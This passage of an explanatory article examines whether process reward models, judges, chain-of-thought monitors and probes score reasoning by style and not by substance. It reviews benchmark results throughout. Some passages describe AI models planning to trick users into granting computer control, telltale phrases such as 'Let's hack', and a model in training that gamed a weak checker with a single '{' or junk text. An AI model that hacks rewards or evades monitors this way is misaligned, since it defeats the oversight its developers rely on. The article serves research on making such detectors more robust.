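# When detectors of good reasoning respond to writing style instead of substance

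## What the detectors do and how style can stand in for substance

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought, or its trace. Developers can inspect the trace as well as the answer, and may find an algebra mistake, a guess that a later sentence treats as fact, or occasionally a plan to cheat on the task. Models produce far more of this text than people can read, so developers use other software to check most of it. A detector is any tool that scores a trace for correctness, soundness or misconduct. Its scores can decide which of several solutions a user receives, what a new model learns in training, and whether a human looks at what an AI agent did.

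Detectors learn to recognize good reasoning from examples, where it usually has a certain style, with even steps, proper notation, and a "therefore" where one expects it. A detector that responds to this style will score well as long as style and soundness occur together. It is therefore rarely possible to tell from accuracy alone whether a detector is responding to style or substance.

### Four detectors and one trace

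Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and had experts mark the first wrong step in each. In one of them a small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, looks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. In paraphrase, the trace goes:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°, so adding or subtracting 360° changes nothing.
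2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is also symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The third step is wrong. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry means cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which leads to the correct answer, 152. The step in the trace leads toward 28 instead. The wording doesn't reveal the error, because the bad step uses "since" and "therefore" just as a good one would.

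Four kinds of detector might process a trace like this.

| Detector | What it reads | What it learns from | Where its output goes | A false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model (PRM) | The question and the steps so far | Steps with right or wrong labels | Choosing among solutions; reward in training | A wrong step that gets a high score |
| Judge | A whole solution or an agent's work | General training, plus instructions in a prompt | Grading; filtering data; labelling steps for PRMs | Unsound work that passes |
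| Chain-of-thought monitor | Another model's trace, often with its actions | Usually a prompt; known misconduct serves for testing | Alarms and human review | Honest work that gets a flag |
| Correctness probe | The model's hidden states | Traces whose answers someone has checked | Confidence estimates; stopping early | A wrong answer predicted to be right |

A PRM is usually a language model with a new output layer that returns a number for each step instead of the next word. The number's meaning depends on the training labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three sources of labels. Human experts can mark each step, which is accurate but expensive, or a general language model can mark the steps instead. The third method has a model finish the solution several times from each step and counts how often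 the completions reach the right answer. The paper uses eight completions per step, and under its preferred rule a step counts as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. The third step of the cosine trace would therefore get a bad label only if all eight completions failed to recover from it, and a strong model might well recover. A PRM trained on these labels estimates the chance of eventual success, while one trained on human labels estimates whether the step is right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no labels. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the scores have two main uses: ranking or steering solutions while a model is answering, and rewarding a model during training.

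A judge needs no special training. Zheng and colleagues asked general models for the number of the first wrong paragraph. On the cosine trace, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview tested the false identity at 30°, found that cos 150° was −√3/2 where the identity required +√3/2, and correctly identified the first wrong step. A judge's blind spots can also affect PRMs, because Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained their final PRMs only on examples where a judge and the completion count agreed about the error.

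Monitors look for intent more than for mistakes, and would flag nothing in a trace about cosines. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a trace that should be flagged because the model plans to trick a user into granting it full control of a computer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists phrases that have revealed models' bad intent, including "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Developers rely on such monitors. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report OpenAI's statement that its own monitor would probably have caught the agents in the hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had it been running at the time. They also list faithfulness, meaning that the trace matches the computation behind the answer, among the conditions for monitoring to work. That is a separate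 problem from style, which can mislead a detector even when the trace is perfectly faithful.

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from its hidden states, the numerical activations inside the model as it processes text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split long reasoning traces wherever words such as "wait" or "double-check" signalled a fresh attempt. They had a second model check the answer in each piece, then trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of the piece. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident enough shortened the text by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. Style can still affect the probe even though it never receives the text, because the model computes its hidden states from the text, including the phrasing. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning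 Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished normal runs from runs with planted errors almost perfectly, so the researchers had to ask whether it had detected hidden self-correction or only the style of the corrupted reasoning.

### From step scores to one score

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, write the score of step i as

r_i = PRM(question, steps up to i).

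Each step's score depends only on the question and the solution up to and including that step. Choosing between whole solutions requires a single score for each, and *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three ways to get one: the score of the last step, the minimum over all steps, or the mean. Suppose a PRM gives the four cosine steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 (invented figures). The last-step score is 0.8, the minimum is 0.2 and the mean is 0.7, so this wrong solution can rank high or low depending on the method used.

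Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the labels. If the scores estimate eventual success, the last score already reflects the whole solution. If they estimate whether each step is right, the minimum makes sense, as does the product, another common choice, because one bad step spoils a derivation. Tiwari and colleagues accordingly used the last step for one family of PRMs, Skywork, and the minimum for another, Qwen. *TrajSelector* (2025), whose scorer reads hidden states step by step and so falls between a PRM and a probe, uses the mean.

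The choice of how to combine step scores also affects how style can change the result. Adding six harmless restatements to the cosine trace, each with a score of 0.9, raises the mean from 0.7 to 0.82 and makes the last-step score 0.9, while the minimum stays at 0.2.

### Style, substance and the cases in between

Style covers the features of a text that can change while its claims and inferences stay the same, including word choice, headings and most differences in length. Substance is the claims and whether each follows from what came before. For example, Tiwari and colleagues word the same step in two ways, as computing the sum of the first three terms and as adding the initial three numbers together, and both versions continue with 2 + 4 + 6 = 12.

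Other features can be style or substance depending on the case. "x is probably 3" makes a weaker claim than "x is 3", so deleting "probably" changes the substance a little, and if a model hedges more when it is wrong, the hedge is evidence of error. Self-checks are similar. In QwQ's critique of the cosine trace, a calculation follows the words "Let me double-check", but without that calculation the words would only be style.

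Changing the order of sentences can be harmless too. Tiwari and colleagues count it as a change of style when a step is reordered to say that Josh now has four apples, since he had two and got two more. But in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that writing down the root of a quadratic equation before the simplifications that lead to it is not a valid next step, even if the root is correct. They train their PRM to score such steps lower. Shortening a solution can also change more than style. Removing padding is harmless, but cutting slightly more removes part of the argument, and Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error.

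Layout directly affects a PRM's scoring, even though it seems purely a matter of style. Different line breaks give the PRM different steps to score, even when the words are the same. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, for instance, split solutions into steps at blank lines. Some models use many blank lines and others hardly any, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model redo the breaks before their experts started marking.

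When an edit in the experiments changes a detector's score, this shows a flaw in the detector only if the edit altered nothing but style.

### How the shortcut arises

Polished writing can go together with correct mathematics even though polish doesn't make the mathematics correct. The most likely reason is that both depend on the writer. A strong model gets more answers right than a weak one, and the two also phrase their answers differently.

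A detector could often be right about the grade-school problems in *ProcessBench* by recognizing which model wrote each solution, without checking the mathematics. In that subset, 37 of the 41 solutions by Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct contain an error, against 2 of the 23 by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has almost fifty times as many parameters. Calling all of the smaller model's solutions wrong and all of the larger model's right would give the correct verdict on 58 of the 64. Across all twelve models in the subset, judging each solution by its model's usual record gives the correct verdict on 274 of 400 solutions, while always answering "wrong" gives 207. This advantage disappears on the two hardest subsets, where every model is wrong more often than right, so judging by the usual record means always answering "wrong".

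Classifiers can easily recognise which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that picked the right one of five chat models 97.1% of the time, and shuffling the words of each response barely reduced its accuracy. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) told eight models apart with 81% accuracy, and still with 72% after another model had paraphrased every response in full (chance is 12.5%). Both teams used general prompts, and Modarres and colleagues saw sharp drops on tightly constrained tasks, so accuracy on mathematical traces may well be lower. Still, the result after paraphrasing means that part of a model's signature lies in what the text says, which rewording can't remove.

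Problem difficulty, like the writer, can affect both style and correctness. Hard problems produce longer solutions and more errors, so length can come to predict failure. The labels also do little to train a PRM to check the reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues found that 73.1% of the labelled steps in PRM800K, a widely used human-labelled training set, are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A PRM that accepts every step would therefore be right about almost three-quarters of them.

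A detector relies on a style shortcut when its score depends on a style feature that went with correctness in its training data. An invented example shows how good this can look. Take 500 correct and 500 wrong traces, where 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones are polished:

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 50 |
| Wrong | 100 | 400 |

A detector that accepts polished traces and rejects plain ones classifies 450 + 400 = 850 of the 1,000 traces correctly, or 85%. It accepts 100 of the 500 wrong traces, a false-positive rate of 20%. Researchers often also report AUROC, which *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines for correctness probes as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here a correct trace scores above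 a wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and ties with probability 0.26. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.85.

Now suppose that every trace is polished but the reasoning is unchanged, perhaps because someone has run the plain ones through a rewriting tool. The detector accepts all 1,000 traces, including the 500 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 50% and its AUROC is 0.5.

The data in the table could come from just two models, one that always writes polished traces and got 450 of 550 right, and another that always writes plain ones and got 50 of 450 right. The detector would then only be identifying which model wrote each trace. Using it to choose among several solutions from the stronger model would not help, because all the candidates are polished and would tie. The choice would be right 82% of the time, the same as a random pick. So a detector can be 85% accurate on a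 mixed pool and still be useless on the output of a single model, which is where people usually apply a PRM. Question difficulty can confound probes in a similar way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* addresses this by also comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

### Two failures and the tests for them

A detector's score may change when only the style has changed, or stay the same when an error is introduced into the reasoning. A detector can have either failure without the other. For example, one that returned 0.7 for every input would be unaffected by style but would miss every error. One that checked the algebra perfectly and then added a small bonus for neat formatting would catch the errors, but its score would still depend partly on style.

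Each failure has its own test. A restyling test changes only the style of a trace and checks whether the score stays the same. A corruption test breaks the reasoning, keeps the style, and checks whether the score falls. Tiwari and colleagues write the change as ΔR, the score after the edit minus the score before, and want it to be near zero under restyling and far below zero under corruption. One of their corruptions adds to a sound step the baseless assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20. Another changes Jeff's walk to work to 8 miles in the question but leaves the solution computing with 3. The two PRMs they tested gave nearly the same scores after rewording but missed some of the corruptions, which is a milder form of the first pattern above.

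The logic of restyling tests predates these detectors. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses Z for whatever should have no influence on a prediction, and X(z) and X(z′) for two versions of one text that differ only through Z. A sound predictor f gives both versions the same output, so f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)). In practice, nobody has the true pair. We don't know how Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct would have worded the exact reasoning that Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct produced, so every restyling test depends on an editor, usually another language model, to approximate it.

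The polish detector in the invented example fails a restyling test only if the edit adds or removes polish. If a rewriting model rewords a polished trace in other polished words, as it probably will unless told otherwise, the score stays the same. Passing the test therefore shows only that the detector ignores the kinds of style the edits changed. Corruption tests have the opposite weakness, because planting an error can also change the style. An irrelevant assumption in the middle of a tidy calculation reads oddly, and the score may fall because of that oddness. Agrawal and colleagues avoid synthetic errors in training partly for this reason.

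Restyling can also introduce errors. Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to check that each restyled solution was still equivalent to the original, and inspected by hand the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5. This is sensible, though the manual check misses faulty edits that changed the score by 0.5 or less.

A simpler check, which needs no editing, is to test whether a rule that ignores the reasoning does just as well. In one experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. The set was small, but the result shows that a monitor's success is not necessarily evidence that the trace contributed anything. The equivalent for probes is a text baseline, a simple classifier that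 uses only surface features.

### When a useful cue stops being useful

A style cue can help predict whether a trace is right. In the invented table, polished traces are right 82% of the time and plain ones 11%, so anyone sorting those traces for human review has good reason to consider style. The cue stays useful only while the mix of writers stays the same and nobody has a reason to add polish.

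Many new models are trained on the output of older ones, and Sun and colleagues warn that they can inherit the older models' idiosyncrasies. The style of good reasoning may then spread faster than the ability to reason well, which moves traces from the "wrong and plain" cell of the table to "wrong and polished" without anyone trying to fool a detector.

Optimisation puts the cue under more pressure, and its mildest form is selection. Agrawal and colleagues analysed the case where a detector accepts or rejects each of many solutions and the system returns one that it accepted. Let p be the share of correct solutions and α the false-positive rate, and assume that the detector never rejects a correct one. As the number of samples grows, the chance of returning a correct solution approaches

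p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If half of the sampled solutions are correct (p = 0.5) and a detector accepts all of those plus 20% of the wrong ones (α = 0.2), 83% of the accepted solutions are correct. If it accepts every wrong solution too (α = 1), the share falls to 50%. Drawing more samples doesn't raise either figure. False negatives do less harm here, because a system that throws away some good solutions can draw more. The labels are reversed for a monitor that flags bad traces. A bad trace that slips through is a false negative, while false positives mostly waste reviewers' time.

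Training puts more pressure on a detector than selection does because it changes the model that does the writing. Whatever raises the score becomes more common, and adding polish is usually easier than learning to reason better. Detectors that do well on fixed data can fail badly during training, and style is only one of the weaknesses a model can exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small model that checked mathematical answers well on a static test and then provided the reward for training another model. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged from those of GPT-4o, the reference. The model in training had found that a single character such as "{", or a long run of meaningless text, could get past the checker.

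*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment. The experimenters trained the same model for 150 steps against each of several deliberately weakened checkers, while an exact checker separately scored every output. Training on the exact score raised performance on unseen problems from 0.731 to 0.871. Three kinds of weakness in the checker led to faults in training and a fourth did no harm, but the faults were not visible in the weakened checkers' scores. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision, so the list was bound to include enough of the right ones.

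## Process reward models scored on reworded and on corrupted solutions

Tiwari and colleagues tested how PRMs score the same solutions after restyling and after corruption. Their data set, PRM-BiasBench, consists of thousands of pairs, each with a solution from *ProcessBench* and a version that GPT-4o edited in one of eight ways. Four of the edits are meant to preserve the meaning, and the other four are meant to corrupt the solution. The researchers scored both versions with two open PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen) and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B (Skywork), and recorded how much the score changed on a scale from 0 to 1.

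### Eight edits to the same solutions

| Edit | Example | Mean change, Qwen | Mean change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Compute the sum" becomes "add" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | A bare division step gets an explanation of why one divides | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | A formula for a beanstalk's height loses its lead-in | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | Josh's total of four apples moves ahead of the reason for it | −0.03 | −0.02 |
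| Mismatched question | A question about a rope sits above a solution about Jeff's walk to work | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Altered numbers | The question now puts Jeff's work 8 miles away, but the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption | A step now assumes, for no reason, that two numbers exceed 20 | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Missing question | The PRM receives the solution alone | −0.07 | −0.20 |

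GPT-4o checked the harmless edits for equivalence and confirmed that each corrupted version contained the intended fault. It did not need to confirm that the original was right. In the paper's example of adding words, the original step divides 8x = 12 by 4 and wrongly concludes that x = 3 (x is 1.5). The longer version keeps the mistake, as a harmless edit should.

The manual check of pairs whose scores moved by more than 0.5 makes sense for the rewordings, where a large change is suspicious, but for the corruptions it checks the wrong pairs. When a planted error barely moves the score, either the PRM missed the error or the error was harmless, and the manual check excluded those pairs. The finding that PRMs miss corruptions therefore relies on GPT-4o's judgement that the planted errors were not harmless.

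### How far the scores moved

The four harmless edits moved the average score by at most 0.04, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.08. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that PRMs have largely overcome the preference for length and style of older reward models, which score whole answers. That seems fair for the edits they tried. All eight averages are slightly negative, perhaps because GPT-4o's wording differs a little more from the text these PRMs were trained on, though that is a guess. A shift of a few hundredths matters little for a single solution, but it could reverse the ranking of two candidates with nearly equal scores, and the averages don't show how often that would happen.

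Altering the numbers in the question is the cleanest corruption because the solution stays identical. That solution now gives the wrong answer, so an estimate of its chance of success should drop to nearly zero. Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by 0.45. Scores cannot fall below zero, so Qwen's scores for the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85, which means it had rated most of them highly. The summary table lists only the changes, not the starting scores, so it does not show whether Skywork's drop of 0.45 was most of the way to zero.

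The false assumptions produced the largest gap between the two PRMs, with an average drop of 0.78 for Qwen and 0.15 for the other. Qwen's changes clustered near −1 and 0. If every change were exactly −1 or 0, that average would imply that about 22% of the planted assumptions had no effect.

Skywork's small drop looks much worse, but the way the researchers combined the step scores may partly explain it. They used the minimum step score for Qwen but the last step's score for Skywork, and that last score estimates eventual success. In the paper's example, nothing later in the calculation depends on the assumption that the two numbers exceed 20. If the solution was heading for the right answer before the edit, it still is, and a good estimate of success should hardly change. Skywork fails here as a check on whether every step is sound, but −0.15 may be about right for a prediction of the final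 answer. Using the minimum for both PRMs would help show how much of the difference comes from the way the scores were combined.

The results for mismatched questions are harder to use because the paper's text and summary table conflict. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises a solution paired with the wrong question, with a peak near −0.8, and that Qwen largely fails to. In the table, however, the mean fall is larger for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

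The table's figures for Skywork rule out a peak as large as the text describes. The standard deviation is 0.25, so a fall of 0.8 lies 2.4 standard deviations below the mean change. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + 2.4²), or 15%, of the pairs can have fallen by 0.8 or more. That is too few for reliable detection, so either the text or the table must be wrong. Skywork's mean and standard deviation for mismatched questions are also identical to those for missing questions, which suggests a copying error, though it could be a coincidence. There is a smaller conflict over false assumptions. According to a figure caption, Qwen misses them, but its mean fall in the table is 0.78. Until these conflicts are resolved, it is safest not to say which PRM handles mismatched questions better.

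### Whether these PRMs are "fluency detectors"

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". When they discuss the static tests alone, they write only that the pattern "could indicate" this. The 2025 version of the paper, which covers the same eight edits, claims only that PRMs can overlook errors in solutions that still read fluently. The researchers also base the stronger claim on two later experiments. In one, they searched for strings of text that raise a PRM's score, and in the other, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to earn high scores.

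The two models' scores hardly change when a solution is reworded, so calling them fluency detectors only makes sense if fluency means something that rewording preserves, such as the general look of a competent solution. GPT-4o writes fluently, so its rewordings are probably as fluent as the originals, and a tidy solution still looks tidy with one false sentence in it. A pure fluency detector would therefore give nearly the same score to every version of a solution, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

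That prediction fits the harmless edits but fails when the numbers in the question are altered. The solution's text is unchanged, and so is its fluency, yet the scores fell by 0.85 and 0.45. Both PRMs must be comparing the solution with the question in some way, at least for numbers.

Their results on unedited solutions also count against the label, at least for Qwen. On *ProcessBench*, a detector has to name the first wrong step or declare the solution sound. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a detector that passes everything scores zero. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 73.5 for Qwen. Fluency may help to tell a strong writer from a weak one, but it is not much help in finding the wrong step, because the sound and unsound steps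 in a solution usually come from the same writer.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score for Skywork, 42.1. On the hardest subset, Skywork found the first error in only 14.0% of flawed solutions and passed only 41.9% of sound ones. A detector that simply favored polished text would have passed more of the sound solutions, unless they were badly written.

PRMs may also miss errors for a reason unrelated to style. Their training data contains more correct steps than wrong ones, which can teach them to lean towards acceptance. Agrawal and colleagues tested Qwen on PRMBench, where language models planted errors of set types and people checked them, and found that it accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps. Retraining it on pairs of right and wrong continuations of the same partial solution lowered the figure to 47.1%. Training on augmented data with the usual objective,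 which judges each step separately, lowered it only to 67.0%.

The retrained PRM's improvement doesn't quite rule out a style shortcut. Most of the wrong continuations in its training were later steps copied from the same solution, so they shared its style and the PRM couldn't have used style to tell them from correct ones. This training would have made both a style shortcut and a general leaning towards "correct" less useful, so the improvement fits either explanation.

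A proper test of the label would vary the fluency itself, for example by rewriting a sound solution with clumsy grammar and no connecting words while keeping every inference, and by polishing an unsound one. Tiwari and colleagues' edits all go from one competent version to another. They establish the narrower conclusion of 2025, that errors can go unpenalised in solutions that read well.

### Scoring a solution without its question

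Removing the question is an odd corruption because it leaves the reasoning intact. Tiwari and colleagues expected a large drop but saw small ones. They were following up on a result from *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, in which Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed, swapped and altered the questions and cut parts of the solutions.

Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured the absolute change in score when they modified the input. With Skywork's smaller 1.5B PRM, removing the question generally changed scores least, swapping in another question changed them moderately, and altering the numbers in the question changed them most, especially on grade-school problems. Removing the second half of the solution often had a larger effect than removing the first half. Among the tests that only removed text, keeping only the final answer had the largest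 effect. Xu and colleagues concluded that reward model scores mainly reflect whether a solution is coherent, and that the field had overstated the role of understanding the problem.

They then tested how this affects best-of-N selection, where a system samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. They used the two Skywork PRMs and two reward models built on Llama 3.1: a PRM and an outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained on whether the final answer is right. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on four mathematics benchmarks.

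| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama ORM, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama PRM, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

(For Skywork 7B with another question, the paper prints 64.7, but the four benchmark scores average 64.5.)

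The loss from removing the question, which Xu and colleagues call minor, looks larger as a share of what selection had gained. For Skywork 1.5B, selection gained 2.1 points, and removing the question took away 0.4 of them, or about a fifth. The Llama ORM lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points, or 29%, and the Llama PRM lost 23%. Only for Skywork 7B was the loss close to nothing, at 0.2 of 3.0 points. With the Llama ORM, removing the question lowered the result as much as removing the first half of the solution, to 32.2 in both cases.

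Best-of-N is also a weak test of whether the question matters. All the candidates answer the same question, so removing it takes the same information away from each. Their scores could all drop by the same amount without changing the ranking, which is one possible explanation for why Skywork's scores fell by 0.20 in the later study while its best-of-N accuracy barely changed.

Removing the question may do so little simply because a solution usually restates its problem. The solution about Jeff opens with him walking 3 miles to work and 3 miles back, from which a reader can reconstruct most of the question. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) bases a reward on this kind of reconstruction. A language model predicts the instruction from the response alone, and the reward is the F1 overlap between the prediction and the real instruction. This would hardly work unless responses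 carried a good deal of information about their questions. The method still needs the real instruction for comparison because a response can also fit a slightly different problem.

A careful human grader would probably produce much the same pattern. If she saw only the solution, she could infer the question, check the arithmetic and give a good mark. But if she were told that the distance was 8 miles, she would mark the same solution wrong. Altered numbers ought to matter more than a missing question because they contradict the solution, while a grader can mostly work out a missing question from the solution.

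The results with swapped questions support the same conclusion. A perfect checker would score every candidate near zero because none answers the rope question. The choice among them would then be close to random, and accuracy would fall to roughly its level without selection. Accuracy fell nearly that far with three of the four reward models. Xu and colleagues read the drop as evidence that reward models prioritise consistency over understanding the problem, but a model that understood the problem would produce the same drop. The exception, Skywork 1.5B, kept 1.0 of its 2.1-point gain when given the wrong question, so some of its ranking must come from the solutions alone.

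The innocent explanation doesn't cover a solution that misreads its question but is otherwise flawless. If the question has Jeff walking there and back and the solution counts only one direction, nothing inside the solution reveals the mistake. A PRM that uses the question should therefore score this solution higher when the question is removed, while a sound solution's score should change little. Xu and colleagues pooled all the solutions and measured absolute changes, which don't distinguish a rise from a fall. Running the same test only on solutions that misread the question, and recording whether scores rise or fall, would show whether a PRM uses the question when the error can't be found without it. The points lost in best-of-N may well come from such cases.

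### Newer process reward models and benchmarks

Later work provides more evidence about missed errors than about style. It also shows how much the results depend on the kind of error and on how the scores are read. Qwen and Skywork differ widely on *ProcessBench* and on the false assumptions, but they score 65.5 and 65.1 on PRMBench in Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' comparison. These are PRMScores, which *MedPRMBench* (2026) defines as an average of the F1 for finding wrong steps and the F1 for recognising right ones, so each step's own score counts. The near tie gives some support to the idea that Skywork's −0.15 partly reflects the use of the last score, though the planted errors also differ between the benchmarks.

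Qwen accepts 69.3% of wrong steps on PRMBench, yet its score fell by 0.78 when GPT-4o planted a false assumption. This is probably in large part because an assumption that appears out of nowhere is easy to spot. Using the lowest step score as the solution's score also helps, because Qwen then has to reject only one wrong step. If a solution had three wrong steps and Qwen accepted each independently with probability 0.69, it would accept all three only about a third of the time. Errors in one solution are unlikely to be independent, so the true benefit is smaller.

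Some newer PRMs write out an analysis of each step before giving a verdict, which could make their scoring less superficial. On PRMBench, this has mostly led them to reject more steps, both wrong and right. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, Qwen caught 31% of wrong steps and accepted 95% of right ones. ThinkPRM-7B, which writes an analysis, caught 51% and accepted 83%. GenPRM-7B, which also does, caught 74% but accepted only 52%. Agrawal and colleagues give GenPRM-7B an overall score of 50.5, while Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list it at 67.4 on the same benchmark, so scores evidently depend heavily on the evaluation set-up. Agrawal and colleagues' own retraining also increased the share of right steps rejected, from 4.3% to 12.7%.

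Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute many of a PRM's errors to the limited information it receives. Their model, GPRM, also receives its own earlier verdicts and the steps after the one it is judging, and it writes its analysis under four fixed headings. The 14B version scores 74.6 on PRMBench and 75.8 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 67.4 and 74.3 for GenPRM-7B. Some of its training data was made by planting errors in solutions. This may help it more on PRMBench, where the errors are also planted, than on *ProcessBench*, where they arose naturally.

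PRMs miss far more errors outside mathematics. Sun, Zhang and colleagues had people mark the first error in 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. Qwen's F1 fell from 73.5 on *ProcessBench* to 26.5 on these solutions. The best PRM they tested, a 72B version of Qwen, reached 37.4, and the general model Gemini-3.8-flash reached 63.8 when asked to find the first error. The four best PRMs missed that error in 52.7% of flawed solutions on average, compared with 26.6% for the four best general models, though the general models more often flagged a sound step before the error. The PRMs did worst on errors of background knowledge, missing 67.2% of them. This is hard to attribute to style, because a PRM that has never learned the relevant biology can't recognise a wrong fact about it, however it is worded.

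PRMs do not always lean towards acceptance. *MedPRMBench* reports that a medical PRM, Med-PRM-Reward v1.0, caught 83.8% of wrong steps but also often flagged correct ones, so its overall score was only 56.1. The idea that PRMs miss errors because they prefer fluent text does not fit this PRM well, since it probably receives fluent text as often as PRMs that lean towards acceptance.

There is much less evidence on rewording. One PRMBench category, multi-solution consistency, comes close to testing it. *R-PRM* (2025) describes this category as handling several valid solutions to the same problem. In the GPRM comparison, Qwen scores 99.7 in the category and Skywork scores 93.2. But a PRM that accepted everything would also do well, since all the solutions are valid, and the solutions differ in more than style.

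All four of Tiwari and colleagues' harmless edits also changed only the solution, not the wording of the question. A result from robotics suggests that rewording the question could affect scores too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that score how well a robot has carried out an instruction, and found that rewording the instruction could produce contradictory scores for the same behaviour. Letting the models reason before scoring made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so. These are general models judging video or images, so the result may not carry over to PRMs for mathematics, but it would be easy to test this by rewording the questions in PRM-BiasBench.

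## Padding, reordering and confident wording

The harmless edits in PRM-BiasBench changed the wording within steps but not their number or order. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) also edited the structure, by adding steps that repeat earlier ones and by moving whole steps around. In a separate edit, it put phrases such as "clearly" in front of each step. The confident phrases made little difference, but padding and reordering each weakened the link between score and correctness in four of the five PRMs. That effect comes partly from the PRMs and partly from how the experiment averaged their step scores.

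### Three edits that should keep the answer

Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 5,000 traces for 1,000 mathematics problems, five for each. The researchers then had the model corrupt half of the traces by inserting an error near the middle and carrying it through to a wrong answer. In a manual review of 200 corrupted traces, 98% kept the tone and formatting of the original, so style alone would identify few of them. The final answer alone determines whether a trace counts as correct. After filtering, 4,687 traces remained.

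Three graduate researchers judged a sample of 500 edited traces without knowing which edit each one had received. The table shows the edits on a short trace that computes a = 2·3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, then a + b = 10.

| Edit | Example | Same answer | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements | A new step sums up that a and b are both known | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Reordering | b comes before a | 94.1% | 88.7% |
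| Confident wording | "Clearly" or "By definition" opens a step | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Reordering broke the reasoning in 11.3% of the traces. The software moved a step only if every variable would still be defined before it appeared, but steps can depend on each other in other ways. A PRM should give a lower score to a trace that no longer makes sense, but the experiment counts the drop against the PRM because the trace keeps its original label.

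Shihab and colleagues report that they filtered out the invalid traces, but they can only have removed ones that someone had checked. If 11.3% of reorderings are invalid, reordering all 5,000 traces would produce about 565 invalid ones, but the filtering removed only 313 traces for any reason. So the results probably still include a few hundred invalid reorderings.

One of the three reordering rules reverses the order of the steps where possible. The other two move the highest-scoring movable step to the front or the back, so they depend on the PRM's own scores. The PRMs therefore didn't all receive the same reordered traces, which makes comparisons between them less exact.

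### Two measures of the damage

The main measure is the loss of correlation with correctness. If S is a PRM's score for a trace, S′ its score after the edit, and Y is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Δρ = ρ(S, Y) − ρ(S′, Y),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation. With a yes-or-no label, this correlation reflects how far apart the average scores of correct and wrong traces are, relative to the overall spread. If half the traces are correct, a correlation of 0.381 puts the two averages about 0.76 standard deviations apart.

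The other measure is the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10% (S′ > 1.1 × S). The two measures can give different results. For example, an edit that raised every score by 0.1 would push many traces past the 10% threshold without changing the correlation.

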